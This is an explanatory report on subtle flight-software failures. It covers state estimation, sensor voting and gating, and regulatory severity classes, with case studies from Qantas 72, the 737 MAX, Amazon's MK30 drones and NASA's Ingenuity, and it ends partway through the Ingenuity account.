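# Subtle, non-catastrophic failures of AI-controlled flight systems

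## How software flies an aircraft, and what a subtle failure is

A subtle failure in a flight system is an error that leaves the system running. The flight software produces a plausible but wrong output without raising a fault flag, and the aircraft acts on it as if it were correct. The aircraft may hold an altitude 300 feet too low, or line up with a taxiway instead of the runway, while every self-test passes. Most of the well-documented cases from real flights involve conventional software, whose rules engineers wrote by hand. Most of what researchers know about neural networks that fly aircraft comes from simulation and test flights.

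Both kinds of software work inside the same chain, which runs from a sensor to a moving control surface and back again.

### From sensor to control surface and back

An aircraft's gyroscopes measure rotation, its accelerometers measure changes in speed, and a satellite receiver gives its position. Some aircraft also have a camera or radar that shows what lies ahead. Most of these readings have to be converted into the quantities the aircraft needs. To hold 3,000 feet, for example, an aircraft needs its altitude, but its barometric altimeter measures air pressure. Software turns that pressure into feet using a reference pressure that a pilot or data link has to supply.

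The software then merges the readings into a state estimate, its current best figures for the aircraft's position, speed, attitude (the angles of pitch and bank) and surroundings. It has to merge them because every sensor is noisy, slow or prone to drift. A common recipe predicts and then corrects:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

The prediction comes from the previous estimate and the known motion. An aircraft at 3,000 feet that climbs at 10 feet per second should be at 3,001 feet a tenth of a second later. K is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight each new measurement gets. If the altimeter now reads 3,006 feet and K is 0.2, the new estimate is 3,002 feet. A low K smooths out noise but makes the estimate slow to follow a real change, and a high K does the reverse.

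Next, the software decides what the aircraft should do, such as keep its height, turn toward the next waypoint or break off a landing. A control law converts that decision into a command for the elevator, the ailerons or the engine. In its simplest form, the command is proportional to the gap between the target and the estimate. The control surfaces move, the aircraft responds, the air pressure outside changes, and the sensors measure the result. The cycle repeats many times a second.

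Engineers call this arrangement a closed loop, because each output changes what the sensors measure next. Autopilots are useful mostly because of it. If a gust pushes the aircraft down 20 feet, the next readings show the drop and the controller brings the nose up, so nobody has to forecast the gust. The loop tends to correct for small flaws in the control law in the same way.

A flaw in the measurement does not cancel. Suppose the altimeter reads 300 feet high. The controller keeps adjusting until the estimate matches the target, that is, until

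true height + 300 = 3,000

and the aircraft settles at 2,700 feet. A better controller only holds the wrong height more exactly. The gap between target and estimate, which is the obvious thing for a monitor to watch, is zero.

Other errors grow. If software calculates position by adding up speed over time, and the speed is wrong by one foot per second, the position is wrong by 60 feet after a minute and 3,600 feet after an hour, unless another sensor corrects it. Errors can also grow when software uses a camera. An aircraft that drifts off the centreline gets a more slanted view of the runway, and if the vision software is less accurate with slanted views, its next estimate is worse too.

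### Written rules and learned components

Engineers can build any link in this chain from written rules or from a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training data or from trial and error. A written rule might make the aircraft climb if it is at its minimum height and the runway is not in view. Anyone on the project can read that rule and dispute it. A neural network that estimates the distance to the centreline from a camera image instead contains many numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusted until the estimates were close to the correct distances on the training images. None of these weights is a rule that people can read and dispute in the same way.

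People accept that opacity because machine learning works well on tasks that hand-written rules handle badly. Deep learning cut the error rate on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, from 26 percent to under 3 percent, according to the US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). For decision and control, the report contrasts older rule-based and model-based systems, which adapt poorly to unfamiliar situations, with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score.

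Their flying example is a racing drone with a controller trained by reinforcement learning. It beat the Swiss drone racing champion by half a second, but after a small change to the track, human champions easily outflew it. The controller was still issuing motor commands, using the same weights on the same undamaged hardware, but the changed track was an out-of-distribution input, one unlike those in training.

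Flight software can be hard for crews to understand even when it follows written rules. In *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, part of its specifications for large aeroplanes, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) notes from service experience that some equipment, especially automated systems, behaves in ways too complex for crews to follow or depends on mode changes they do not expect. The agency links such designs, which use conventional software, to incidents and accidents. After a failure, an investigator can usually find the written rule that produced a bad command, and an engineer can rewrite it, but in a trained network there may be no single place to look.

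### Flight autonomy, mission autonomy, and what is flying in late 2026

A second division, independent of the first, is between flight autonomy, the software that keeps the aircraft flying, and mission autonomy, the software that decides what it should do. The US Air Force buys the two from different companies for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets intended to accompany a crewed fighter. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* explains that the autopilot of General Atomics' YFQ-42A is part of the flight autonomy, while Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are developing the mission autonomy, an "AI pilot" that directs the flight software on basic instructions from a human operator. The crash in the headline, in April 2026, was caused by the flight autonomy, when the autopilot miscalculated the aircraft's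 weight and centre of gravity.

An aircraft described as having an "AI pilot" may or may not use a trained network for its mission software. Errors in that software are not necessarily the most dangerous. A mission error sends a well-flown aircraft to the wrong place, but a wrong state estimate can disrupt both the mission software and the software that flies the aircraft. Even a good planner will produce a bad plan if it starts from the wrong position.

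The combat aircraft are well into testing. The YFQ-42A resumed flying in May 2026 after a pause. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that during the pause, ordinary airmen rather than engineers or test pilots flew several sorties with Anduril's rival YFQ-44A. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition from internal* (Stassis, 2026) reported on December 1 that the YFQ-42A had fired an AIM-120 missile from its internal weapons bay at a digital target over the Mojave Desert.

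Civil developers favour the Cessna Caravan, a single-engine utility aircraft. One converted by Joby Aviation left Concord, California, on September 8, 2026, and reached the Outer Banks of North Carolina about a week later (Browning, 2026, *Joby completes autonomous coast-to-coast US flight*). It taxied, took off, navigated and landed autonomously across 3,199 miles and several stops, according to Joby Aviation's *Joby Completes First-Ever Fully Autonomous Flight Across the United States* (2026). It rerouted around thunderstorms and used a busy airport near Phoenix that it had not visited before. Supervisors watched from as far as 2,323 miles away, and a safety pilot on board made no control inputs. In October a competitor, Reliable Robotics, began flying its own automated Caravan at Albuquerque's main airport under a federal programme that collects data for future certification standards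 (Daleo, 2026, *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program*).

"Autonomous" in these accounts means that nobody on board worked the controls. Conventional navigation, autopilot and landing software can in principle handle the whole flight, so neither Caravan is evidence about learned components unless its maker says that one was flying. Learned controllers have flown the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the Air Force uses for research. Completing a crossing of that length without control inputs is a real achievement, but a safety pilot intervenes when something looks wrong, so a count of interventions includes only the errors that somebody noticed.

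### A blank altimeter and one that reads 300 feet high

Imagine two altimeters going bad on the same flight. One goes blank. The other shows 3,000 feet when the aircraft is at 2,700.

The blank instrument is a loss of function, in which the value is missing or flagged as invalid and the pilot or the software can turn to a backup. The other instrument gives a misleading output, a wrong value presented as valid. The US Federal Aviation Administration counts both as failures. Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance on the safety of systems in large aeroplanes, defines a failure as anything that keeps a part from working as intended, whether the part stops altogether or malfunctions.

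The FAA's *AC 25-11B* (2014), which covers cockpit displays, defines misleading information as incorrect information that the crew does not detect because it appears correct and credible. A value is no longer misleading once a monitor flags it or if it is obviously absurd. A Caravan's altimeter that shows 90,000 feet is therefore only a nuisance. An altimeter reading that is 300 feet off can seem correct, and the instrument itself may be working properly, because setting the reference pressure ten hectopascals too high adds nearly 300 feet to the reading.

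Under this definition, whether a value is misleading depends on who or what receives it. A pilot who comes out of cloud and sees the treetops too close can check the altimeter against that view. Software will use a reading of 90,000 feet like any other unless an engineer has added a check for it, so a larger share of wrong values can be misleading on an aircraft without a pilot.

In the FAA's example classifications, misleading data can be more serious than missing data. The FAA rates the loss of barometric altitude on all the primary displays, with the standby instrument still working, as major to hazardous. It rates misleading altitude on both primary displays as catastrophic. It gives the same rating to misleading altitude on one primary display together with a failed standby, because the crew may be unable to tell which instrument is right.

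This ranking has exceptions. Losing every altimeter, including the standby, is also catastrophic. The order reverses for heading, where losing all displays is catastrophic but misleading heading on both pilots' displays is major to hazardous. For vertical speed, both cases are major. The agency gives these classifications as examples, and they do not replace an assessment of the particular design.

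Much of the engineering against misleading outputs aims to turn them into losses of function, because a missing value is usually better than a wrong one. The FAA advises designers to detect an erroneous value and remove it from the display or put an X through it, and to use separate processors to compute a value and to check it. In a subtle failure, the system does not remove or mark the wrong value.

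The FAA calls a failure latent if nothing detects or announces it when it occurs. A latent failure may remain for months in a backup pump that nobody has needed, whereas a subtle failure is already affecting the control loop. The agency also distinguishes failures from errors, which include mistakes in requirements, design or implementation. If a network misjudges an unfamiliar runway while its hardware is healthy and the network is unchanged since training, that fits the definition of a development error better than that of a failure. In this report, "subtle failure" covers both, as does the regulators' broader term "failure condition", which may arise from failures, errors or a mixture.

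### What "non-catastrophic" means

Regulators classify failure conditions by the severity of their effects and require more severe conditions to be rarer. The table lists four classes. A fifth class, for conditions with no effect on safety, has no probability target.

| Class | Effect | Usual target for large aeroplanes, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 or rarer, with no calculation required |
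| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work for the crew, possibly injuries to passengers | About 1 in 100,000 or rarer |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million or rarer |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane | About 1 in a billion or rarer |

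These are the FAA's figures. EASA grades severity in much the same way, and its definition of a minor condition, as Bentley (2024) restates it for a training company, is nearly word for word the same as the FAA's. The one-in-a-billion figure came from dividing a total risk among the conditions that could destroy an aeroplane. Older European guidance, *AMJ 25.1309*, started from a total of one in 10 million flight hours, which allows one in a billion for each of a hundred such conditions.

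Nobody can confirm a number like that by flying, because a thousand airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than three centuries to reach a billion hours. Joby's crossing amounts to perhaps 16 or 17 hours at a Caravan's cruising speed. The FAA treats the figures as guidelines that supplement engineering judgment, and it also requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, regardless of its calculated probability.

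Neither a Caravan nor a combat drone is a large aeroplane in the regulatory sense. The scale is also an awkward fit for uncrewed aircraft, because much of its wording concerns the workload and distress of a flight crew, and it is not obvious how to apply that to a supervisor 2,000 miles away. It is still the scale people commonly use to describe how bad a failure is.

"Non-catastrophic" describes a failure's effect, not the size of the error or its cause. With the same altimeter, software and 300-foot error, the effect depends on the phase of flight. In cruise, where controllers typically keep aircraft 1,000 feet apart vertically, the error uses up a little under a third of the separation, and quite possibly nobody ever learns of it. On an approach through cloud that relies on barometric altitude for height, the aircraft reaches the ground while the state estimate still puts it 300 feet up.

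Under the FAA's guidance, anyone classifying a failure condition has to consider the phase of flight, the weather and anything else that might intensify the effect, including other faults. Conditions that are minor or major on their own can be hazardous or catastrophic in combination. A separate, working system that does a similar job counts as an alleviating factor. For example, a radio altimeter, which times the echo of a radio signal from the ground, would expose the 300-foot error well before touchdown, provided that a person or software compares the two readings.

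## How a wrong sensor reading passes the checks

If two altimeters disagree by 300 feet, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. With a third altimeter, software can go by the majority. It can also compare each reading with the altitude predicted from the aircraft's recent motion, and discard a reading that is too far off. These two standard defences against a misleading output work well when a single sensor suddenly goes wrong, but much less well when several go wrong together or one goes wrong slowly.

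The airliners described here all used conventional automation. No learned component played a part in any of the accidents.

### Two frozen sensors against one good one

Voting software usually takes the median, or middle value, of the sensor readings. If three sensors read 2.2, 2.4 and 50 degrees, the software uses 2.4, whereas an average would give about 18. Many systems also drop a sensor whose reading stays too far from the median for too long.

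Voting is much less reliable when one cause can make several supposedly independent sensors wrong in the same way, which engineers call a common-mode error. Suppose each of three sensors has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour. If the failures are independent, the chance that two fail in the same hour is about 3 in 10 billion. If one failure in a thousand has a cause that also affects a second sensor, that chance is about 3 in 100 million, a hundred times higher.

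On November 27, 2008, XL Airways Germany flight 888T, an Airbus A320, took off from Perpignan in southern France for a series of checks before the aircraft's return to its owner, Air New Zealand. The A320 has three angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes that measure the angle at which the air meets the aircraft. If that angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift, so the flight software normally stops the pilot from reaching that angle. Three days before the flight, workers had rinsed dust off the fuselage without protecting the vanes. David and Sartorius (2011), two of the French investigators, explain in *Hands across the sea* that water inside two of the sensors froze during the cruise and blocked them.

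The vanes stopped at 4.2 and 3.7 degrees, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the official French report. Both readings were ordinary for cruise and agreed with each other. Whenever the true angle was above 4.2 degrees, the median of the three readings was 4.2, however high the working sensor read.

The crew then tested the stall protection at about 4,000 feet, instead of the 10,000 or more that Airbus's manual required. The captain slowed the aircraft, pulled the stick all the way back and waited for the protection to activate, but it never did. The third sensor eventually set off the stall warning when the nose was 18.6 degrees up and the speed had fallen to 99 knots. By then the automatic trim had moved the horizontal stabiliser fully nose-up, and soon afterwards the flight controls reverted to a mode without automatic trim. When the captain added thrust, the nose rose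 further and he could not counter it. All seven people on board died, about a minute after the first warning.

The investigators also blamed the improvised test and the crew's lack of training for it. On an ordinary flight, though, the same two sensors might have disabled the protection without anyone finding out.

Vanes that freeze at a high angle cause the opposite problem, because the software pushes the nose down to prevent a stall that isn't happening. This seems to have happened to an Airbus A321 in 2014. Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014* describes a captain who had to hold the stick more than halfway back just to stay level. A technician on the ground first suggested switching off air data unit 3, which didn't help. About 40 minutes later he suggested that sensors 1 and 2 had frozen, which would mean unit 3 had been the good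 one. The crew switched off unit 2, and the aircraft then flew level without the constant pull, according to the interim report by the BFU, Germany's accident investigators. The flight controls had reverted to a mode with fewer protections. The crew had in effect replaced a misleading output with a loss of function, and they landed safely.

### How a single faulty unit got past the vote

Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia on October 7, 2008, when one of its three air data units began to send brief false values, or spikes. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011), the unit was probably attaching one quantity's value to another's label, and it sent false angles of attack as valid data.

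Taking the median of the three angle-of-attack sensors would have ignored the wrong readings. Airbus did not use a median for angle of attack because two of the three vanes sit close together on the right side of the fuselage. If the aircraft slips sideways, both can be wrong in the same way, which would make the median wrong even though the left vane is correct. Something similar happened on a test flight in December 1991, when readings from the right side were temporarily wrong and the software rejected the left one. Airbus then redesigned the software to use the average of sensors 1 and 2, with extra checks.

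The new checks depended on two time limits. If sensor 1 or 2 strayed too far from the median, the computers kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If the sensor stayed that far off for more than one second, they rejected its unit for the rest of the flight. After the 1.2 seconds, they took one new sample without comparing it with the other sensors, because a unit with a lasting fault should already have been rejected.

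On Qantas 72 the faulty unit got between the two limits:

1. A spike lasting less than a second made the computers hold the last good value, 2.3 degrees. It was too short for them to reject the unit.
2. When the 1.2 seconds ran out, another spike was present, at 50.6 degrees.
3. The computers averaged it with the correct 2.3 degrees from the other sensor and got about 26 degrees, well into a stall.
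4. Two protective functions together moved the elevators 10 degrees to push the nose down.

The captain pulled back, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. The dive threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes later.

In its safety assessment, Airbus had foreseen a nose-down command that the crew could not counter. It had identified one way this could happen, with two units giving wrong angles at once, and put the probability below one in a billion per flight hour. Nobody had noticed that the redesign that dealt with a common-mode error had also made it possible for one faulty unit to cause such a command alone.

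The aircraft still met its numerical target. The ATSB agreed with classifying the event as hazardous, and one case in more than 28 million flight hours is within the limit for that class. Airbus later removed the 1.2-second hold and added a check for oscillating readings, according to a separate ATSB notice (2011).

### The JetBlue dive and the A320 recall

A flight computer can also produce a wrong value when every sensor is correct. Airbus suspects that this happened on October 30, 2025, to a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice by the French investigation agency BEA, reports that the aircraft pitched down in cruise for four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, probably while control was passing from one elevator aileron computer to another. It lost only about 100 feet, and the autopilot stayed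 engaged. But 18 passengers and four cabin crew had minor injuries, according to US investigators' preliminary findings, reported in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*.

Airbus concluded that the computer was vulnerable to solar flares when it ran a software version called L104. Energetic particles can change stored data without damaging the hardware. (The ATSB had considered a particle strike as the trigger for Qantas 72, but did not have enough evidence to decide.)

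On November 28, European regulators ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before flying the aircraft again after November 29. The recall covered around 6,000 aircraft, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*. Ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* reported that the fix for most of the newer aircraft was essentially to undo a recent software update, which took a few hours at most, while older ones needed new hardware. In the United States, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) applied to 2,007 aircraft, about 550 of which were likely to need the change.

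Regulators responded so strongly to a loss of 100 feet because the worst case was an elevator movement violent enough to overload the structure. The explanation is still tentative. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July, describes the computer's malfunction only as a possible contributing factor.

### Aircraft that carried a second sensor and did not use it

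Redundant sensors don't help if the software acts on only one of them. On February 25, 2009, Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800, was approaching Amsterdam at nearly 2,000 feet when its left radio altimeter began to show minus 8 feet. The Dutch Safety Board found that the autothrottle took its height from that altimeter and accepted the reading as valid. The autothrottle reduced the engines to idle, as it would just before touchdown. The autopilot kept the aircraft on the glide path by raising the nose, so the speed fell while the flight path still looked right. The crew noticed too late, and the aircraft stalled and crashed short of the runway, killing nine people. The right altimeter had been working correctly, so comparing the two would have shown a difference of nearly 2,000 feet.

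The same pattern occurred with angle of attack on Boeing's 737 MAX. The aircraft's larger engines could push the nose up in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser to lower the nose when the angle of attack was high. The aircraft has two vanes that measure this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time, alternating between them from flight to flight according to *Candidate Software Process Flaws for the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm* (2020). *A Promise Theoretic Account of the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm Affair* (2020) points out that MCAS acted on that one reading even if the other vane's was very different.

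Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In the first, Lion Air flight 610, Indonesia's accident investigators found that the left angle-of-attack vane read about 20 degrees higher than the right one until the flight data recording ended. According to Curran, Kennings and Shin (2023) in *Is Boeing 737-MAX Still Safe?*, the pilot recovered 21 times in a row before he handed over to the co-pilot, who lost control. Boeing's revised MCAS compares both vanes. With only two, it cannot tell which is right when they disagree, so it does nothing and the aircraft loses the function.

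### A drift slow enough to pass

The second defence needs only one sensor and a prediction. It uses the filter from the previous section:

new estimate = prediction + gain × (measurement − prediction)

Before each update, the software compares the measurement with the prediction. If they differ by more than a set limit, called the gate, it discards the measurement and keeps the prediction.

Take a drone standing still on the ground, so that the predicted position is simply the previous estimate. The filter updates once a second with a gain of 0.2 and a gate of 3 metres. If the position sensor jumps by 10 metres, the gate discards the reading. Now let the sensor drift by 0.5 metres per second instead, and ignore noise:

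| Second | Measurement (m) | Prediction (m) | Gap (m) | New estimate (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 2.77 | 2.23 | 3.21 |
| 60 | 30.0 | 27.5 | 2.5 | 28.0 |

The gap grows at first, but a larger gap also pulls the estimate along faster. It levels off when each update moves the estimate exactly as far as the sensor drifts:

0.2 × gap = 0.5, so gap = 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 metres

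The discrepancy is inside the filter's gate, so the filter never rejects a reading. After a minute, the position estimate is wrong by 28 metres even though the drone has not moved.

This gate catches only drifts faster than gain × gate, here 0.6 metres per second. At 0.7 metres per second, the filter rejects the ninth reading and every later one, leaving the estimate about 3.3 metres off, so the faster drift does much less harm.

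A gate of 2 metres would have caught the slower drift too, but a tight gate also rejects good readings, because measurements are noisy and gusts move aircraft in ways the prediction misses. A more capable filter, one that estimates speed as well as position, can do worse, because it may treat the drift as real movement at 0.5 metres per second. The gap between the predicted and measured positions then shrinks towards zero. Accelerometers help little once the drift is steady, because they measure changes in speed and a constant speed produces none.

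### Counterfeit satellite signals

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. Those signals are very weak when they reach an aircraft. Jamming masks them with noise, so the receiver usually reports that it has no position. Spoofing replaces them with counterfeit signals, so the receiver reports a false position as valid.

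Extra receivers do not protect against counterfeit signals, because they all pick up the same ones and agree with one another. This is a common-mode error that comes from outside the aircraft. A sudden jump of 50 miles is easy to detect, but a false position that gradually moves away from the true one is harder to detect, for the same reason that a drifting sensor is.

Much of the interference that airliners encounter comes from military activity near conflict zones. OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and flight operators, estimated that spoofing affected about 1,500 flights a day by August 2024, up from 300 in January. Countries around the Baltic reported that interference, including jamming, affected nearly 123,000 flights in the first four months of 2025.

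The false position can spread to other systems. A terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground. If the position is false, the system may give a pull-up warning at cruising altitude or fail to give one near a mountain. Crews who get repeated false alarms may switch the function off or stop trusting it. Some aircraft use satellite positions to correct their inertial navigation, which tracks movement with gyroscopes and accelerometers. On those aircraft, the error can remain after the counterfeit signals stop.

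### Sensors that fail differently, and checks against physics

One remedy is to combine sensors that work on different principles, because a single cause is less likely to make them wrong in the same way. Ice can jam two identical vanes, but it does not affect a gyroscope inside the fuselage. Similarly, counterfeit radio signals do not directly affect inertial navigation. Inertial navigation drifts, however, and may be off by a mile or more after an hour, so it can then expose a false jump of 50 miles but not a shift of half a mile.

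Software can also check whether the readings are physically possible together. In steady flight with the wings level,

angle of attack ≈ pitch angle − angle of climb

Qantas 72 was cruising level, so its angle of attack should have been close to its pitch angle, and a reading of 50.6 degrees was impossible. The XL Airways aircraft had its nose 18.6 degrees up at 99 knots when the stall warning sounded. If its angle of attack had been 4.2 degrees, as two of its sensors indicated, it would have been climbing at about 2,500 feet per minute, which is very unlikely for an airliner that had slowed down with reduced thrust. This check would have favored the third sensor's reading over theirs.

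A reading can also be implausible given the one before it. Mykel Kochenderfer, who researches aviation software at Stanford, gave Aerospace America the example of an airspeed of 200 knots followed a second later by zero. Software that weighs probabilities would give the zero little weight. A slow drift is harder for it to detect because no single change looks unlikely.

Curran and colleagues built a check of this kind into SA-MCAS, a proposed replacement for MCAS. The check estimates the pitch angle from the rate of climb and the angle of attack from the pitch, using simple statistical relationships fitted to simulated normal flights. If a vane's reading is too far from the estimate, the software does not act on it. An arbiter then decides whether the pilot or the automation should control the stabiliser.

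SA-MCAS was tested only in simulation. Its arbiter handled every modelled sensor error correctly, including stuck values, constant offsets and gradual drifts. In 180 simulated flights where the pilot pulled the aircraft into a stall, all of the aircraft crashed with Boeing's revised MCAS, while 68 recovered with SA-MCAS. Recovery depended largely on height. None of the 36 aircraft recovered when the pilot began to pull up 80 seconds into the flight, but 28 of 36 did when the pilot began at 160 seconds, when the aircraft was higher.

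The perfect score on sensor errors came from a limited test. The same simulator supplied both the normal flights and the tests, and the injected errors affected only the angle-of-attack sensors. The arbiter uses altitude readings to check those sensors, so a fault that corrupted both could still lead it to the wrong decision. Its design also assumes that either the pilot or the automation is right, so if a bad reading has misled both, it has no safe command to choose.

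## Autonomous aircraft that acted on false information

The aircraft in this section had nobody on board, so people had little or no chance to step in when the software acted on a wrong value, whereas the airliner crews in the previous section could sometimes overrule it. As far as anyone has shown, the fault in every case lay in conventional software rather than a neural network.

Although Amazon's drones use computer vision, which may well include learned components, US investigators blamed two of the crashes on a wrong altitude that followed a software update. OECD's *Amazon Drone Incident* (2025), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, instead attributes them to an "AI malfunction".

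### How software decides that an aircraft has landed

An aircraft that lands vertically has to stop its rotors soon after touchdown. If they keep running on a slope, the controller may tip the aircraft over while levelling it. Stopping the rotors in the air removes all the lift. The software therefore needs a rule for deciding when the aircraft is on the ground. That rule can fail by detecting a landing that has not happened or by missing a real one.

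Designers can trade one error against the other. Suppose that each landing sensor gives a false "on the ground" signal on one flight in 1,000, misses a real landing equally often, and fails independently of the others:

| Rule for stopping the rotors | False landing in the air | Missed landing |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors | About 2 in 1,000 flights | 1 in a million |
| Both of two sensors | 1 in a million | About 2 in 1,000 |
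| Any two of three sensors | About 3 in a million | About 3 in a million |

Failing to detect a landing usually leaves the rotors turning until another signal arrives or a person intervenes, but falsely detecting one in flight stops the rotors and the aircraft falls. The "either" rule is therefore a poor choice for stopping rotors, unless something else confirms that the aircraft is near the ground. Common-mode errors would make all these figures much worse.

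### Aurora's air taxi and a burst of vibration

Aurora Flight Sciences, an American aircraft developer, built the Pegasus Passenger Air Vehicle as a prototype air taxi with eight electric lift motors. On June 4, 2019, a pilot in a building at Manassas Regional Airport in Virginia was flying it remotely, without passengers. Test engineers noticed brief data dropouts and abnormal motor speeds, so the team decided to end the flight, and the pilot commanded an automatic landing. The aircraft descended slightly, then its motors went to idle and it dropped onto the runway, breaking its tail and the booms that held the motors.

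The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explained the cause in its *Aviation Investigation Final Report*. The airframe had started to vibrate at a resonant frequency, and the structure carried the vibration to the flight controller. During an automatic landing, the software checked for two signs of touchdown, either of which was enough to switch the autopilot to ground mode and idle the motors. One was a signal from the squat switches, which close when the landing gear meets the ground. The other was a spike in jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

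Jerk is a natural choice, because a touchdown changes the acceleration abruptly, but vibration does so too. For a steady vibration,

peak jerk = 2π × frequency × peak acceleration

Take a touchdown in which the acceleration rises by 2 g in a twentieth of a second, g being the acceleration due to gravity. The jerk is 40 g per second. A vibration of only half a g, at 50 cycles per second, peaks at about 157 g per second. Judged by jerk alone, this fairly mild shaking looks like a much harder landing than the real one. (These figures are illustrative, not Aurora's.)

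Aurora's engineers had based their threshold on earlier acceleration measurements, but the vibration on this flight was stronger and briefly exceeded it. This triggered the shutdown even though the squat switches were open, because the rule required only one of the two signs of landing. The aircraft also carried a radar altimeter that would have shown it was still in the air, but the landing logic did not use it in this test configuration.

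The pilot's decision to land early may have made things worse. The NTSB report describes the touchdown logic as part of the automatic landing, so the command to land probably put the aircraft into the mode in which vibration could stop its motors. The report does not describe any later changes to the design.

### Two Amazon drones that stopped their motors in the air

Amazon's MK30 is a delivery drone that takes off, flies and lands autonomously. On December 16, 2024, the company was testing new software on it at its range in Pendleton, Oregon. One drone dropped its package at a dummy house and flew back to its landing pad, where it cut power to all six propellers at 217 feet and fell. Four minutes later, another MK30 did the same at 183 feet. *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg story republished by Claims Journal, reports these heights.

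The NTSB attributed the loss of power to "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", according to the copy of its record in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025) reports that the agency told the New York Post that the drones had wrongly registered a landing.

Accounts conflict on why the altitude reading was wrong. Bloomberg, citing NTSB documents, blamed rain. The MK30 measured its height with lidar, which times the reflections of laser pulses, and the update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain. Raindrops reflect some laser light, so a sensor set to pick up fainter reflections could plausibly report a surface just below the drone. According to Drone News Africa, Bloomberg had earlier reported that Amazon connected the software fault with light rain. However, FLYING's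 *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says the NTSB's final report records no rain in the area that day.

The final report should normally count for more than documents from an unfinished investigation, so rain is best treated as unproven. It is hard to rule out completely because a light shower can miss the nearest weather station. The NTSB record lists the weather as good enough to fly by eye, but pilots can often do that in light rain. In both accounts, new software produced a false altitude that caused the drones to shut down their motors.

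The other dispute is about two sensors that Amazon removed. The MK30's predecessor, the MK27, had a lidar and two squat switches, metal prongs that were pushed in when the drone touched the ground. One of Bloomberg's anonymous sources said that the MK27 confirmed a landing when two of these three sensors agreed. Amazon left the switches off the MK30, and three people familiar with the crashes told Bloomberg that the switches might have prevented them. One of them suggested that Amazon removed the switches because the MK27 was meant to be able to land in customers' yards, whereas the MK30 drops packages from about 13 feet.

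Amazon called the reporting "misleading", and its spokesperson said that it was irresponsible to assume a different system would have prevented the crashes. The spokesperson also said that the company had found ways to replicate the removed sensors. Switches alone don't guarantee safety, as Aurora's crash shows, but if the source described the MK27's rule correctly, two open switches would have overridden a false lidar reading at 217 feet. Amazon's remedy also suggests that a cross-check was missing. The company told Bloomberg, Claims Journal's source, that it now used several sensor inputs so that a wrong lidar reading could no longer cause an accident.

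Amazon paused deliveries in January 2025 because, it said, dust around Phoenix could interfere with an altitude sensor and, in extremely rare cases, give the drone a wrong altitude. It said this had never caused a safety event in service, and that the crashes were not the "primary reason" for the pause. On March 12, the FAA approved a test plan that covered updates to the altitude sensing, according to FLYING's *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action*, and deliveries then resumed. By then the MK30 had made 5,166 test flights, totalling 908 hours.

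Unlike a worn part, a software error is present in every drone with the same update, and similar conditions can trigger it in all of them, as the two crashes in four minutes show. A spare drone with that update is therefore not a backup, just as an extra satellite receiver is not a backup against counterfeit signals.

### Ingenuity's sixth flight: correct pictures with the wrong times

Ingenuity, a small NASA helicopter, made 72 flights on Mars between 2021 and 2024. Radio signals take minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so nobody could steer it. Its software tracked the helicopter's motion with gyroscopes and accelerometers and adjusted the controls 500 times a second. Small errors in those sensors add up, so the software corrected its estimate of the helicopter's motion with a ground-facing camera that took 30 pictures a second.

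NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, by the helicopter's chief pilot, Håvard Grip, describes how the software made each correction. It read the picture's timestamp and predicted where rocks and ripples from earlier pictures should appear at that time. It then compared the prediction with where they actually appeared and used the difference to correct its estimate of the helicopter's position, speed and attitude.

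About 54 seconds into the sixth flight, on May 22, 2021, one picture went missing. Every later picture was intact but had the wrong timestamp, so the software compared it with a prediction for a different moment.

If a picture's timestamp was off by one frame, a thirtieth of a second, a helicopter flying at 4 metres per second would have moved about 13 centimetres in that time, and the software would treat this distance as an error in its position estimate. Tilting also shifts the ground in the picture, so a wrong timestamp creates a false error that changes with every movement. Ingenuity kept correcting for these false errors, which made it swing back and forth, at times by more than 20 degrees, and its power use spiked.

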